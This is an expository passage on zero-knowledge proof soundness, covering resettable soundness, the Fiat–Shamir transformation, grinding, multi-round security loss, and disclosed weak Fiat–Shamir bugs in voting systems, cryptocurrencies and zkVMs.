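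A prover that computes its own challenges from a public hash function, as in the Fiat–Shamir transformation, has this power without physical access to a machine. It can privately discard a message that produces an unfavorable challenge and try another.

### Resets that bring back the same coins

So far, the verifier has drawn new coins after every restart. A device that loads a stored random seed at startup, or a virtual machine restored from a saved copy, may reuse the same coins. The prover can then learn a challenge in one run and prepare for it in the next.

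A cheating prover can defeat Schnorr's protocol with one reset, even when the challenge is 128 bits long. The cheater sends any first message, notes the challenge and resets the verifier. It then chooses a response, computes a first message that fits both the response and the challenge, and passes when the verifier repeats the challenge. If the protocol instead uses 128 one-bit challenges and the verifier stops at the first wrong answer, the cheater guesses wrongly in about 64 rounds. Each wrong guess requires one reset, so the cheater needs about 65 runs, including the first.

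*Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) defines a protocol as resettably sound if it remains sound against a prover that can reset the verifier between sessions and make it reuse the same random coins. The prover may run as many sessions as its computing power allows and choose a new claim for each. The probability that the verifier accepts a false claim in at least one session must be negligible.

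The solution uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs no feasible computation can distinguish from random strings without the key. The verifier draws a secret key s once. In each round, it applies the function with key s to the transcript so far, including the claim, and sends the output as its challenge instead of tossing coins.

A prover that resets the verifier and repeats the same messages gets the same challenges and learns nothing new. If it changes a message, the verifier computes the next challenge from a different transcript, so the new challenge looks unrelated to the old one. In Schnorr's protocol, for example, a cheater that has seen the challenge 5 can compute a first message that fits 5, but sending that message changes the challenge.

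The prover can still return to an earlier point by replaying the messages up to that point and then sending a different message. The pseudorandom function thus turns a reset with known coins into a state-restoration attack, and the original protocol must remain sound against it.

### When the method works

Barak and colleagues prove that this method is secure if the original protocol has a constant number of rounds. Suppose a resetting prover sends m messages, the protocol has c rounds, and the challenges come from a truly random function. They convert this prover into an ordinary one that cannot reset the verifier. The new prover guesses in advance which c of the m messages will belong to the successful session, forwards only those to the real verifier, and answers the others itself with random strings. The guess is right with probability at least 1/m^c, so resetting can increase the success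 probability by a factor of at most m^c.

With c = 2 rounds, m = 2^20 (about a million) messages and an original error of 2^(-128), the bound is m^c·2^(-128) = 2^(-88), plus the small chance of exploiting a flaw in the pseudorandom function. With 128 rounds and 256 messages, m^c is 2^1024 and the bound is useless. The danger is real, because a prover that can rewind the verifier would defeat a protocol with 128 one-bit challenges in about 256 tries by replaying and changing its messages.

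The original protocol must also use public coins. The prover constructed in the proof has to invent challenges for the sessions it does not forward. This is easy with public coins, because each challenge is just a random string. If the challenges depended on hidden coins, the prover might be unable to find coins that fit the messages already sent.

The proof also requires an argument of knowledge, meaning that an efficient procedure can extract a witness from any prover that convinces the verifier. Without this procedure, an efficient test might be unable to detect whether the verifier had accepted a false claim, and so could not use that event to distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one.

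Finally, the prover must have bounded computing power, because an unbounded prover could search for keys that match the challenges it has seen. Barak and colleagues show that this limitation applies beyond their construction. They prove that resettably sound zero-knowledge proofs against unbounded provers exist only for problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve. This is because a verifier fixes a limited number of coins while the number of sessions has no fixed limit, so at some point its behavior in the next session becomes almost predictable. For bounded provers, resettably sound zero-knowledge arguments exist for all of NP if there are hash functions for which it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same output.

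The result for bounded provers depends on Barak's earlier protocol. A black-box simulator convinces the verifier by running and rewinding it, which a resetting prover can also do. If a resettably sound protocol had such a simulator, a cheater could run it against the real verifier. The simulator would therefore have to fail on false claims, so anyone could separate true claims from false ones without a prover, by running the simulator against a private copy of the verifier. Barak's simulator avoids this problem because it needs the verifier's program with the coins written in, which a prover that can only reset the verifier does not have.

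Bitansky and Paneth later built a resettably sound zero-knowledge protocol without Barak's technique. Their main tool is a proof that no general method can scramble every program so that its code reveals no more than running it would. Their simulator also uses the verifier's code.

### The secret key counts as coins

The verifier's operator can publish the code of the pseudorandom function and the rule for applying it to the transcript, but not the key s. In the security proof, s replaces all the coins the verifier would have tossed, so it counts as part of the coins, even if a programmer stores it in the same file as the source code. Likewise, when a language model is the verifier, its weights are part of its program, but the secret random seed it uses to choose questions is not.

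If the key leaks, a prover can cheat in Barak's protocol. Suppose the verifier computes r by applying the function with key s to the claim and z. A prover that knows s can commit in step 1 to a short program that does the same computation. The verifier then replies with the string that this program prints, so the prover can complete step 3 for any false claim on the first attempt, without resetting the verifier.

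A leaked key may do less harm in other protocols. In Schnorr's protocol, a cheater that knows s can try different first messages, computing the challenge for each, until it gets a challenge it has prepared for. This takes about a million tries with 20-bit challenges, which a laptop can do offline, but about 2^128 tries with 128-bit challenges.

The Fiat–Shamir transformation derives challenges in the same way but without a secret key, so every prover can compute them. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) uses a toy protocol inspired by Barak's to explain why some protocols then lose soundness.

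## Fiat–Shamir: replacing the verifier's coins with a hash function

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the prover compute the challenge itself, by applying a public hash function to its own message, instead of receiving it from a live verifier. They wanted to turn identification protocols, in which people prove who they are in a live exchange, into digital signatures. The same step removes the interaction from other public-coin protocols, and cryptographers now use it for many kinds of proof.

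### The algorithm

In a public-coin protocol with three messages, the prover sends α, the verifier replies with a random challenge β, and the prover answers with γ. Let x be the claim and H a hash function whose outputs are as long as the challenges. The Fiat–Shamir version has four steps:

1. The prover chooses α as it would in the live protocol.
2. It computes β = H(x, α).
3. It computes the answer γ to this challenge and publishes α and γ.
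4. Anyone who wants to check the proof computes H(x, α) again and applies the original verifier's test to α, β and γ.

Rothblum's *The Fiat-Shamir Transform* gives the rule for protocols with more rounds. If the prover's messages so far are α₁ to αᵢ, the next challenge is βᵢ = H(x, α₁, …, αᵢ). The hash does not need the earlier challenges as inputs, because x and the earlier messages determine them. The prover works through all the rounds alone and publishes its messages together. Changing one message changes every later challenge.

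In the example of Schnorr's protocol with y = 13, the honest prover sent a = 8 and answered the challenge 5 with 5. If the hash of (13, 8), reduced modulo 11, is 5, the prover publishes the pair (8, 5). A reader then recomputes the challenge and applies the verifier's test.

To sign a message m, the prover hashes m along with y and a. If someone alters m, the challenge changes, and with long challenges the old answer almost certainly fails.

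*Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft specification for the Internet Research Task Force, builds the procedure from two operations. Absorbing mixes data into an internal state, and squeezing produces unpredictable output from that state. A program can absorb the claim and each message in turn and squeeze out a challenge when it needs one, without rehashing the whole transcript.

### Proofs for many readers

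A transcript of a live Schnorr run is poor evidence for a third party, who cannot tell whether the challenge was chosen after the commitment a. In the Fiat–Shamir version, the prover computes the challenge by hashing a, so any reader can recompute it and confirm that a came first.

A signature must be checkable without interacting with the signer, because its recipient may check it years later or show it to somebody else. Blockchains need non-interactive proofs because thousands of computers check the same proof and cannot each interact with the prover. STARKs, which are short proofs that a long computation was done correctly, are common on blockchains. According to Starknet's *Explore the Full Security Analysis of STARK*, all deployed STARK systems are non-interactive. Removing the interaction helps even with a single verifier, since a protocol with 60 rounds would otherwise need 60 exchanges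 over a network.

### The prover now computes every challenge

The verifier's program is now deterministic and includes H, so the prover can compute the challenge for any message it is considering. It still has to choose each message before computing the challenge. Security depends on the prover being unable, when the statement is false, to find a message that hashes to a challenge it can answer.

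For example, the cheater that runs Schnorr's protocol backwards picks the challenge 5 and the answer 4, and computes a = 4. The forgery works only if the hash of (13, 4) is 5, which has probability 1/11 for a hash function with random-looking outputs. If the hash is something else, the cheater tries another answer, and nobody sees the failed attempt.

A deterministic verifier cannot be sound against unlimited provers for claims outside NP. Even for claims in NP, the Fiat–Shamir verifier usually accepts some proofs of false claims, because there are so many possible first messages that a few hash to a challenge that lets a cheating prover succeed. Finding such a proof should take an infeasible number of hash evaluations, so the result is an argument (sound only against computationally bounded provers) even if the interactive protocol was a proof.

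### The random-oracle argument

The standard justification comes from David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern, who published it in 1996 and in fuller form in *Security Arguments for Digital Signatures and Blind Signatures* (2000). They replace H with a random oracle, an idealised hash function that returns a fresh random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated.

The random oracle samples the challenge for α only when the prover queries it on (x, α). The prover must therefore choose α before the challenge is determined, as it would with a live verifier.

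Suppose x is false and the live protocol is a three-message proof with soundness error ε. For any α the prover submits, at most a fraction ε of the challenges have an answer that the verifier accepts, so each query returns such a challenge with probability at most ε. The probability that at least one of Q queries does so is at most Qε. The prover might also publish an α that it never submitted, in which case the reader's query is one more chance to get such a challenge. The prover therefore succeeds with probability at most (Q + 1)·ε, which is about Qε.

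This calculation fails for an argument, where every challenge may have a valid answer but one that is hard to find. Rothblum instead turns a cheater that uses the oracle into one that faces a live verifier. Suppose the first cheater makes Q queries, including the one its published proof depends on, and succeeds with probability δ. The second cheater runs the first as a subroutine and guesses in advance which query the proof will depend on. It answers the other queries with random strings. When the guessed query arrives, it sends the α in that query to the verifier and returns the verifier's challenge as the oracle's answer.

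The subroutine receives random strings either way, so it behaves as it would with a real oracle. The guess is right with probability 1/Q, so the live cheater succeeds with probability at least δ/Q. Since a cheater in the live protocol succeeds with probability at most ε, δ is at most Qε.

Pointcheval and Stern wanted to show that forging a signature is as hard as finding the secret key. In their forking lemma, they run a forger twice with the same coins and the same oracle answers up to the critical query, and with new answers from there on. If both runs end in a forgery with the same first message a, the two forgeries contain responses to different challenges, which in Schnorr's scheme reveal the secret exponent.

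The two runs may not end with the same first message a. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)* (Attema, Fehr and Klooß, 2023) describes a prover that prepares Q first messages, looks at all Q challenges, and uses them to choose at random which message to complete. Changing one oracle answer changes the choice, so the second run completes the same message with probability only 1/Q. In general, the forking lemma finds Schnorr's secret with probability about δ²/Q, or roughly one in four million for a forger that succeeds half the time after a million queries.

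A Fiat–Shamir proof can still be zero-knowledge because the simulator can set the oracle's outputs, while a cheating prover can only query the oracle. As in the interactive protocol, the simulator chooses a challenge and prepares α to fit it. It then sets the oracle's output for (x, α) to that challenge.

### What Q private attempts cost

Suppose the live protocol has a soundness error of 2^(-100) and a cheater can evaluate the hash function 2^60 times. The bound on the cheater's chance of success becomes 2^60·2^(-100) = 2^(-40), or about one in a trillion. At a billion evaluations per second, 2^60 evaluations would take one machine 36 years, or a thousand machines two weeks.

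A soundness error of 2^(-40) can be adequate in a live protocol, because the verifier would notice long before a cheater had made a trillion attempts. With a hash function, the cheater makes those attempts on its own computer and publishes only the one that worked. Designers therefore state the security of a Fiat–Shamir proof by relating a cheater's probability of success to the work it does. In the definition Starknet uses, a system has 96 bits of security if a cheater that does t units of work succeeds with probability at most t/2^96. For example, a cheater that does 2^86 units of work succeeds with probability at most 2^(-10).

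A second risk is that a prover who commits to long messages by hashing them finds two messages with the same hash. It can then swap one for the other after it knows the challenge. Any two of the prover's t hash evaluations might collide, so this risk grows with t² and is at most t²/2^s for an s-bit hash. With 192-bit hashes and a protocol that contributes t/2^96, the total is t/2^96 + t²/2^192. The two terms are equal at t = 2^96, which is why Starknet counts 95 bits for this combination instead of 96.

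### Grinding and proof of work

Cryptographers call the search for a favorable challenge grinding. A smaller ε defends against it, but in a STARK the verifier then has to check more positions in the prover's committed data, which makes the proof longer. Some systems instead make each attempt require more computation.

In the scheme Starknet documents for its S-two prover, the prover first makes all its commitments. It must then find a 64-bit number, called a nonce, before it can compute the challenge that selects the positions to check. Hashing the nonce with the transcript so far must give an output that starts with a required number of zeros. LambdaClass' *STARKs protocol* specifies a similar step, in which the required number of zeros is also part of the hashed data.

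With 20 required zeros, an honest prover needs about a million hash evaluations, which takes a laptop around a second. It does this work once, whereas a cheater has to find a new nonce every time it changes a commitment in the hope of a better challenge. An attack that needed 2^80 attempts now needs about 2^100 hash evaluations. The proof grows by only 64 bits, and the verifier does one extra hash evaluation. If each checked position halves a cheater's chance of success, requiring 20 zeros lets the verifier check 20 fewer positions at the same security level.

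Proof of work protects only the challenge that comes after it. If an earlier challenge has a soundness error of 2^(-80), a cheating prover can grind on that challenge without solving any puzzles, then solve the same single puzzle an honest prover would.

### Protocols with many rounds

A prover that computes its challenges from a hash function can go back to any earlier round and change its message to get a new challenge. A protocol with many rounds therefore needs state-restoration soundness. The protocol with 128 one-bit challenges lacks this property, so a cheater could defeat its Fiat–Shamir version with about 256 hash evaluations.

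Attema and colleagues put the general bound for a protocol with μ challenges at about Q^μ·ε, which is weak. With ten challenges and 2^60 hash evaluations, the factor Q^μ is 2^600, so ε would have to be 2^(-640) to leave an error of 2^(-40). They observe that designers often ignore this loss.

The loss is not limited to protocols repeated in succession. Attema and colleagues show that it also affects many multi-round protocols when a verifier runs several copies side by side to reduce the error. Suppose a protocol has two challenges and a cheater passes if either one is lucky, each with probability 2^(-10). One copy has an error of about 2^(-9), and eight copies together have an error of about 2^(-72). With a hash function, a cheater can split the work:

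1. It varies its first messages until the first challenge is lucky in four particular copies, which takes about 2^40 attempts.
2. It keeps those messages and varies its second messages until the second challenge is lucky in the other four copies, which takes about 2^40 more.

The attack takes about 2^41 (two trillion) attempts, rather than the 2^72 suggested by the interactive protocol's soundness error. *Fiat-Shamir Security of FRI and Related SNARKs* warns that a drop from 100 to 70 bits of security would be devastating in practice, and that losses at least this large can occur with just two rounds.

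### Round-by-round soundness

Round-by-round soundness, which Canetti and colleagues introduced in 2019, rules out such attacks because it requires a false claim to stay doomed after each challenge, except with a small probability. *On Soundness Notions for Interactive Oracle Proofs* (Block, Garreta and colleagues) generalises the definition by giving each round i its own bound εᵢ on that probability. Doomed transcripts need not be efficiently recognisable, because only the security proof uses the distinction.

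In the random-oracle model, each hash evaluation counts as one challenge, so a cheating prover who makes Q evaluations succeeds with probability at most about Q·ε_max, where ε_max is the largest of the εᵢ. For the eight parallel copies, ε_max cannot be much below 2^(-41), because the two-step attack would otherwise fail.

Many useful protocols have a small error in every round. A three-message protocol is k-special-sound if a witness can be computed from valid answers to k different challenges that share the same first message. A false claim has no witness, so for any first message at most k − 1 challenges can have valid answers. If there are C possible challenges, the error is therefore at most (k − 1)/C. Block and colleagues extend this argument to protocols with many rounds, with a separate k and C for each round.

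Attema and colleagues prove that if a prover that doesn't know a witness passes a live special-sound protocol with probability at most κ, it passes the Fiat–Shamir version with probability at most (Q + 1)·κ. *The Fiat—Shamir Transformation of (Γ1, . . . , Γμ)-Special-Sound Interactive Proofs* (Attema, Fehr and colleagues, 2026) extends this bound to a wider class of protocols, including those in which the verifier opens a random selection of committed values, as in STARKs. The factor Q + 1 is essentially the best possible, because a cheater can always make that many independent guesses.

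All these bounds assume that the prover has a classical computer. For special-sound protocols, Block and colleagues derive a bound against quantum computers that grows with Q² instead of Q. If the interactive protocol has an error of 2^(-100) and the prover evaluates the hash function 2^40 times, the quantum bound is 2^(-20) and the classical bound is 2^(-60), ignoring constant factors and hash collisions.

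### Why the coins must be public

Anyone can evaluate H, so it cannot produce a secret. In the private-coin protocol for graph non-isomorphism, if the verifier's secret choice of graph came from a hash of the two graphs, the prover could compute the same hash and name the right graph every time without any grinding, even if the graphs were isomorphic.

A secret key would hide the pick, but then only the holder of the key could check the proof, and the prover would again need a live verifier to send it the renumbered graph. In a public-coin protocol, the prover sees each challenge in full, so the hash reveals nothing that a live verifier would hide, and only the timing of the challenge matters. The Goldwasser–Sipser conversion can turn a private-coin protocol into a public-coin one before the hash is applied, but the new protocol's honest prover may need far more computing power.

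### What the random-oracle proof assumes

In the random-oracle proof, the protocol and the hash function H are independent. Neither the definition of a true claim nor the verifier's test depends on how H works, and everyone, including a cheating prover, can use H only by submitting inputs. The answer to a new query is therefore unrelated to anything else in the run.

No real hash function fits this description. A random function from 256-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs would take 2^264 bits to write down, while the program for SHA-256, a common hash function, fits on a page or two. The cheater has that program and can study it, run part of it, or include it in another program. The last option matters because some protocols prove claims about programs.

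*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes the usual practice as using a concrete hash function anyway and arguing that any attack could only come from a weakness in that function. According to *Does Fiat-Shamir Require a Cryptographic Hash Function?* (Chen, Lombardi and colleagues), this practice rests on the expectation that, for the protocol in question, the real hash function is indistinguishable from a random oracle.

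A hash function that behaves like a random oracle is sufficient for security, but not always necessary. Chen and colleagues prove that Schnorr signatures on short messages can be secure with a hash that only adds the first message, the signed message and a fixed random number modulo a prime. Their proof assumes that the forger treats the underlying group as a black box, so the difficulty of forging comes from the group rather than the hash. For other protocols, they show that the hash function must supply some difficulty of its own. Whether a hash function is good enough therefore depends on the protocol it is used in.

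## Fiat–Shamir errors in deployed systems

Programmers who implement the Fiat–Shamir transformation have to decide which values to hash. If they leave out a value that affects the final check, the prover can compute the challenge first and choose that value afterwards. This mistake has appeared repeatedly in voting software, cryptocurrencies and systems that prove a program ran correctly.

### Solving for the missing value

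Suppose the verifier checks that a + c·v = b modulo 97. The prover supplies a, b and v, and the program computes the challenge c by hashing a and b but not v. A cheater picks a = 20 and b = 50, hashes them and gets, say, c = 7. The cheater then solves 7v = 30 modulo 97. Since 7·14 = 98, which is 1 modulo 97, v is 30·14 = 420, which is 32 modulo 97. The verifier computes 20 + 7·32 = 244, which is 50 modulo 97, and accepts.

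If the hash included v, changing v to 32 would also change c. Longer challenges don't help when the hash omits v, because the cheater can solve the equation as easily with 2^128 possible challenges as with 97.

### Weak and strong Fiat–Shamir

The input most often omitted from the hash is the claim being proved. *How Not to Prove Yourself* (Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi, 2012) distinguished the strong version of the transformation, which hashes the claim and the prover's first message, from the weak version, which hashes only the first message. Earlier papers had not clearly separated the two.

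In the small example of Schnorr's protocol, with p = 23 and g = 2, the prover claims to know the exponent behind a public key y. Under the weak version, a cheater can pick the first message a = 8 and the answer z = 9, then hash 8 to get, say, the challenge 5. The cheater then solves 2^9 = 8·y^5 modulo 23 for the key and gets y = 12, which makes both sides equal to 6. In a group of realistic size, the cheater would have a valid proof that it knows the key's exponent without actually knowing it.

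The weak version is safe if the claim is fixed in advance. In a login system, for example, a cheater needs a proof for a key that someone else has already registered, so a proof for a new key is useless. The weak version can be unsafe when the prover can choose all or part of the claim while constructing the proof.

### Helios

Voters and election officials are in this position, because they publish ciphertexts together with proofs about them. The Université catholique de Louvain has used the Helios voting system to elect its president, and the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) has used it to elect its board. A Helios voter encrypts a 0 or a 1 for each candidate and attaches a proof that the ciphertext contains one of these two values. Officials called trustees add up the encrypted votes, decrypt only the total, and prove that they decrypted it correctly. Helios used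 the weak version of Fiat–Shamir for all these proofs.

The proof that a vote is 0 or 1 consists of two smaller proofs, one for each value. The voter can complete only one honestly, so they are allowed to choose the challenge for the other and work backwards from it to construct that proof. The two challenges must add up to the hash c, which determines the challenge for the honest proof.

Helios computed the challenge c from the first messages of the two proofs, but not from the ciphertext or the election's public key. Corrupt trustees could prepare the first messages for a ballot containing, say, 50 votes, compute c, and only then choose the election's private key x. Each proof passes only if its partial challenge equals a particular linear function of x, and the two partial challenges must add up to c. Together, these conditions give one linear equation, which the trustees solve for x.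 They then open the election with that key and have a colluding voter submit the ballot. The ballot's proof that it contains 0 or 1 passes, and nobody can distinguish it from an ordinary proof.

Bernhard and colleagues successfully tested their attacks on the live Helios system. This attack seems to work for only one ballot per election, because the key has to fit that ballot's first messages. In the Louvain presidential election and the IACR's 2010 election, voters could select only a limited number of candidates, which also limited how many votes a false ballot could add. Bernhard and colleagues concluded that such a ballot could not have changed either result. Elections in which voters may approve any number of candidates have no such limit.

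In another attack, a dishonest trustee proves a false decryption, so the count produces nonsense and nobody can tell who was responsible. If the trustees also knew the random numbers all voters used for encryption and controlled one voter, they could announce any result they liked.

### The Swiss voting system

Seven years later, researchers found the same error in sVote, which Scytl had developed for Swiss Post. Four cantons had used an earlier version since 2016, and Swiss Post wanted approval to offer version 2.1 to all voters. In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues describe how sVote was meant to protect voters whose computers might be infected. Each voter receives by post a sheet with a secret code for each possible answer. After voting online, the voter checks that the system returns the codes for the answers they chose.

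The voter's computer sends the encrypted vote, together with encrypted data from which the servers work out the codes that the voter checks. It must prove that the vote and the data match. The hash in one of these proofs omitted the encrypted vote, so a malicious program could prepare the data for the right codes, compute the challenge, and then solve for an encrypted vote that made the proof verify. The voter would see the expected codes and believe the vote had been recorded, but the encrypted vote would decrypt to nonsense.

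The proof that officials had decrypted votes correctly had the same fault. In simplified notation, the verifier checks that C₀^z = B·C₁^c, where C₀ and C₁ belong to the claim about the ciphertext and B belongs to the proof (Lewis 2019). The program computed c by hashing C₁ and B but not C₀. A cheating official could choose C₁ and B, compute c and the answer z, and then solve for C₀. With the forged proof, the official could replace valid votes with nonsense that nobody would count.

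Haines and colleagues published false ballot proofs that passed the checks in the code released for review. They note that sVote's written security analysis described an apparently correct decryption proof, but Scytl specified and implemented a different one. Because of these and other flaws, no canton used the system in the May 2019 referendum or the federal elections that October. Swiss law required publication of the code, and the researchers doubt that systems in countries without such a rule are any safer.

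Hashing the claim does not always prevent fake proofs. Belenios, another voting system, did not use the weak version, but Cortier, Gaudry and Yang found in *How to fake zero-knowledge proofs, again* (2020) that someone who had corrupted the voting server and the decryption trustees could still fake a proof in certain circumstances.

### Cryptocurrencies

A forged proof can be worth far more in a cryptocurrency, where it may create money. Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022) revealed faulty hashing in several implementations of modern proof systems. One of these systems, Bulletproofs, shows that a hidden number lies in a permitted range, for instance that a payment isn't negative. Programmers could have followed the original Bulletproofs paper exactly and still gone wrong because, as ZKProof explains, the hash the paper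 recommended left out the commitment to that number.

A survey of more than 75 implementations, completed in 2023, found 36 cases of weak Fiat–Shamir across 12 proof systems (Dao, Grubbs and colleagues, 2024, *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*). The paper also gives explicit attacks on four of these systems, including Bulletproofs and PLONK, a widely used system that proves a computation was done correctly.

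PLONK's verifier adds up the public inputs and outputs of the computation, each multiplied by a weight that depends on a challenge. If the hash omits these public values, a cheater can fill the rest of the proof with arbitrary data and compute the challenges. The cheater then calculates the weighted sum needed to pass verification, picks all but one of the public values freely, and solves for the last. That value will look random, so the attack works only if the application accepts a random-looking number as one of the public values.

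When someone spends a coin on Dusk Network, the transaction publishes a random-looking number that marks the coin as spent without revealing which coin it was. Dao and colleagues showed that an attacker could create a coin worth a trillion DUSK by solving for a value of this number that made a forged proof pass verification. They reported the flaw in March 2022, four days before Dusk launched a test network, and Dusk deployed a patch in April. No users' money was at risk, but the researchers don't know whether anyone carried out the attack, because forged proofs look the same as honest ones.

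Incognito Chain had a similar flaw in its Bulletproofs code. Its main network launched in November 2019 and was patched on 1 May 2023, so an attacker could have created money there for about three and a half years. Here too, no one could have detected this from the proofs alone.

### When the hash omits a prover's message

Even if the hash includes the claim, it may leave out something that the prover sends later. Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov, in *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, found this fault in SnarkJS, a library on which nearly 5,400 GitHub projects depended. Its PLONK code computed most challenges from only the latest message instead of the whole transcript. A cheating prover could therefore choose its messages in reverse order. It could pick its third message, compute the point at which the verifier would check the proof, and then choose its second message and finally its first to fit that point.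 The fault lasted from May 2021 to May 2023, and Nguyen and colleagues know of no resulting loss.

*The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* (Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov) describes a narrower omission in another PLONK verifier. At the end of a proof, this verifier checks two equations. To save work, it multiplies the second by a challenge u and adds it to the first. If the two equations are off by e₁ and e₂, the combined equation is off by e₁ + u·e₂. A prover that has already fixed e₁ and e₂ is unlikely to get a u that makes this zero. But if the prover knows that u will be 5, it can arrange errors of −15 and 3, which cancel.

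The last two parts of the proof, W₁ and W₂, affect these errors, but the verifier computed u without hashing them. A cheater can therefore fill in the rest of a false proof, compute u, and solve two linear equations:

W₁ + u·W₂ = A

z·W₁ + u·z·ω·W₂ = B − F₁ − u·F₂

Here A and B come from any valid proof, F₁ and F₂ come from the false one, and z and z·ω are the two points at which the verifier checks the false proof. The equations have a solution unless z or u is zero, and with that solution the verifier always accepts. This attack is stronger than the one on Dusk because the cheater can choose all the public values instead of having to solve for one.

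Ciobotaru and colleagues warn that programmers may assume a challenge like u needs less care because an honest prover never uses it to compute its proof. The researchers found the flaw in September 2023 while auditing an unreleased verifier for Linea, a network that processes Ethereum transactions. The maintainers of gnark, the library behind the verifier, published a critical security advisory the following month. The researchers have released a program that forges a proof for any public input.

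### Ambiguous encodings

A program can also hash every value and still fail to bind the prover to them. Nguyen and colleagues describe libraries that joined a list of numbers into one string with a fixed separator. If the separator is "|", the lists ("a|a", "a") and ("a", "a|a") both become "a|a|a", so they have the same hash however good the hash function is.

Some libraries let several parties share control of a cryptocurrency key. One proof in these libraries ran many copies of a protocol with one-bit challenges in parallel. It joined the first messages into one string and hashed that string to get the challenge bits. A cheating prover could prepare one message that worked for challenge 0 and another that worked for challenge 1, chosen so that rearranging them left the joined string unchanged. The prover could then hash the string to learn the bits and put the messages in the matching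 order without changing the hash.

The cheater succeeds if the number of zeros in the hash equals the number of messages in the list prepared for 0. With 128 bits and 64 messages of each kind, this happens about 7% of the time, so a forgery takes about 14 attempts on average. Forging this proof allowed a malicious member of the group to recover the shared key from a single signature. As of mid-2023, the fault affected libraries maintained by Binance and several other companies.

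### Solana's confidential transfers

Solana is a large blockchain with an optional feature that hides the amounts people send. According to Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, the program that checks the proofs for this feature had already been audited when a researcher reported, on 16 April 2025, that it left some components out of the hash. The report included a working forgery. Engineers began distributing a patch the next day, found a similar fault elsewhere in the code, and patched that as well.

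On 10 June, another researcher reported a further omission. A transfer may carry a fee, which is either a percentage of the amount or a fixed maximum. To hide which one applies, the sender proves that the encrypted fee is one of the two. As in the 0-or-1 proof in Helios, the prover chooses one of two partial challenges, and the verifier subtracts it from c to get the other.

zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains what went wrong. The verifier combined three equations using a new challenge w, but did not hash the prover's partial challenge before computing w. The combined equation is linear in that partial challenge, so a cheater could choose it last and cancel the errors. Programmers are used to challenges that come from the verifier and don't need hashing, but this one came from the prover.

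An attacker could set any fee and so destroy a recipient's tokens or create new ones for the account that collects fees. The fix was a single line of code. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) on the June flaw says that engineers disabled confidential transfers the day after the flaw was reported and switched off the whole proof-checking program on 19 June. It adds that hardly anyone was using the feature.

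### Six systems with the same fault

In March 2026, the security firm OtterSec disclosed that six more proof systems had left values out of their hashes. Most of them are zkVMs, which prove that a program run on given inputs produced a given output. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes the fault in each.

Jolt, built by the investment firm a16z, makes heavy use of sumcheck. To shorten the proof, its prover omits one coefficient in each round. In the simplest case, each round's polynomial is a line c₀ + c₁X whose values at 0 and 1 must add up to the current claim C. Since 2c₀ + c₁ = C, the prover sends only c₀ and the verifier computes c₁ = C − 2c₀. The next claim is the line's value at the challenge r, which is c₀ + r·(C − 2c₀). This is linear in C, so the claim after any number of rounds is linear in the original C.

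Jolt's proofs contained the starting claims, but the hash did not include them. The earlier example g = x₁x₂ + x₁ modulo 97, whose true sum is 3, shows how a cheater could use this:

1. It sends 7 as the first c₀ and gets, say, r₁ = 10. The next claim is 7 + 10·(C − 14) = 10C − 133.
2. It sends 20 as the second c₀ and gets, say, r₂ = 4. The final claim is 20 + 4·(10C − 133 − 40) = 40C − 672.
3. The verifier will compare this with g(10, 4) = 50. Solving 40C − 672 = 50 modulo 97 gives C = 52.

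The cheater then writes 52 into the proof as the claimed sum. The verifier fills in the missing coefficients to fit 52, arrives at 50 and accepts. In Jolt itself, the verifier combines several sumchecks and uses their claims in more than one stage, so a cheater has to solve a small system of linear equations for a few claims.

The other five systems differ mainly in what the hash omits and how hard the resulting equations are to solve.

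| System | Omitted from the hash | What a forger has to solve | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed values of committed polynomials | A small linear system | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | Each component's claimed share of a sum that must be zero | A small linear system | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | Public data, including the program's output and final memory state | Equations with unknowns in denominators | 31 October 2025 |
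| Ceno | Claimed results for memory reads, memory writes and table lookups | A quadratic equation | 5 March 2026 |
| Expander | Public inputs | Linear equations | 21 January 2026 |
| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | One linear equation over hundreds of bits | 29 December 2025 |

In Binius64, the equation fixes only 128 bits. If a forger can vary 500 bits of the public data, about 2^372 versions satisfy it.

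OtterSec based a public contest on the Jolt and Nexus flaws. Entrants had to forge a proof of a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. No counterexample exists, so any accepted proof is a forgery.

OtterSec partly blames academic papers for the recurring fault, because they usually describe and analyse the interactive protocol, where the order of messages fixes each value automatically, and leave the programmer to decide what to hash. Dao and colleagues make the same criticism and add that the first versions of the PLONK and Bulletproofs papers specified the hash incorrectly.

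Large proof systems also consist of layers written by different people, each of whom may assume that another layer hashes a value. Hashing takes time, so programmers are tempted to skip values that seem harmless. Ordinary tests rarely catch the omission because they use an honest prover, whose proofs pass either way. Tests that randomly alter a proof almost never produce a forgery, because a forger has to solve for exactly the right value.

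### Forgeries and thefts

Researchers have built working forgeries against many of these systems, but none of the disclosures reports a confirmed theft or a stolen election. This is more reassuring where an attack would leave traces. Forged proofs on Dusk and Incognito look like honest ones, and the payments hide their amounts, so money created with forged proofs could go unnoticed. On Solana, zkSecurity argues that misuse of the June flaw would have been detectable, because the recipient and the authority that collects fees can decrypt the amounts, and it found no sign of misuse.

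### Transcript libraries

The basic remedy is to hash an unambiguous encoding of the full claim, the public parameters and every earlier message from the prover. Nguyen and colleagues suggest including the previous challenge in each new hash, so that earlier messages affect all later challenges.

A transcript library computes each challenge from everything the program has absorbed so far. This would have prevented the SnarkJS fault, where the program dropped earlier messages. But Merlin, a widely used transcript library, cannot detect when a programmer forgets to add a value. zkSecurity notes that Solana's code used Merlin, which did not prevent the flaws of 2025.

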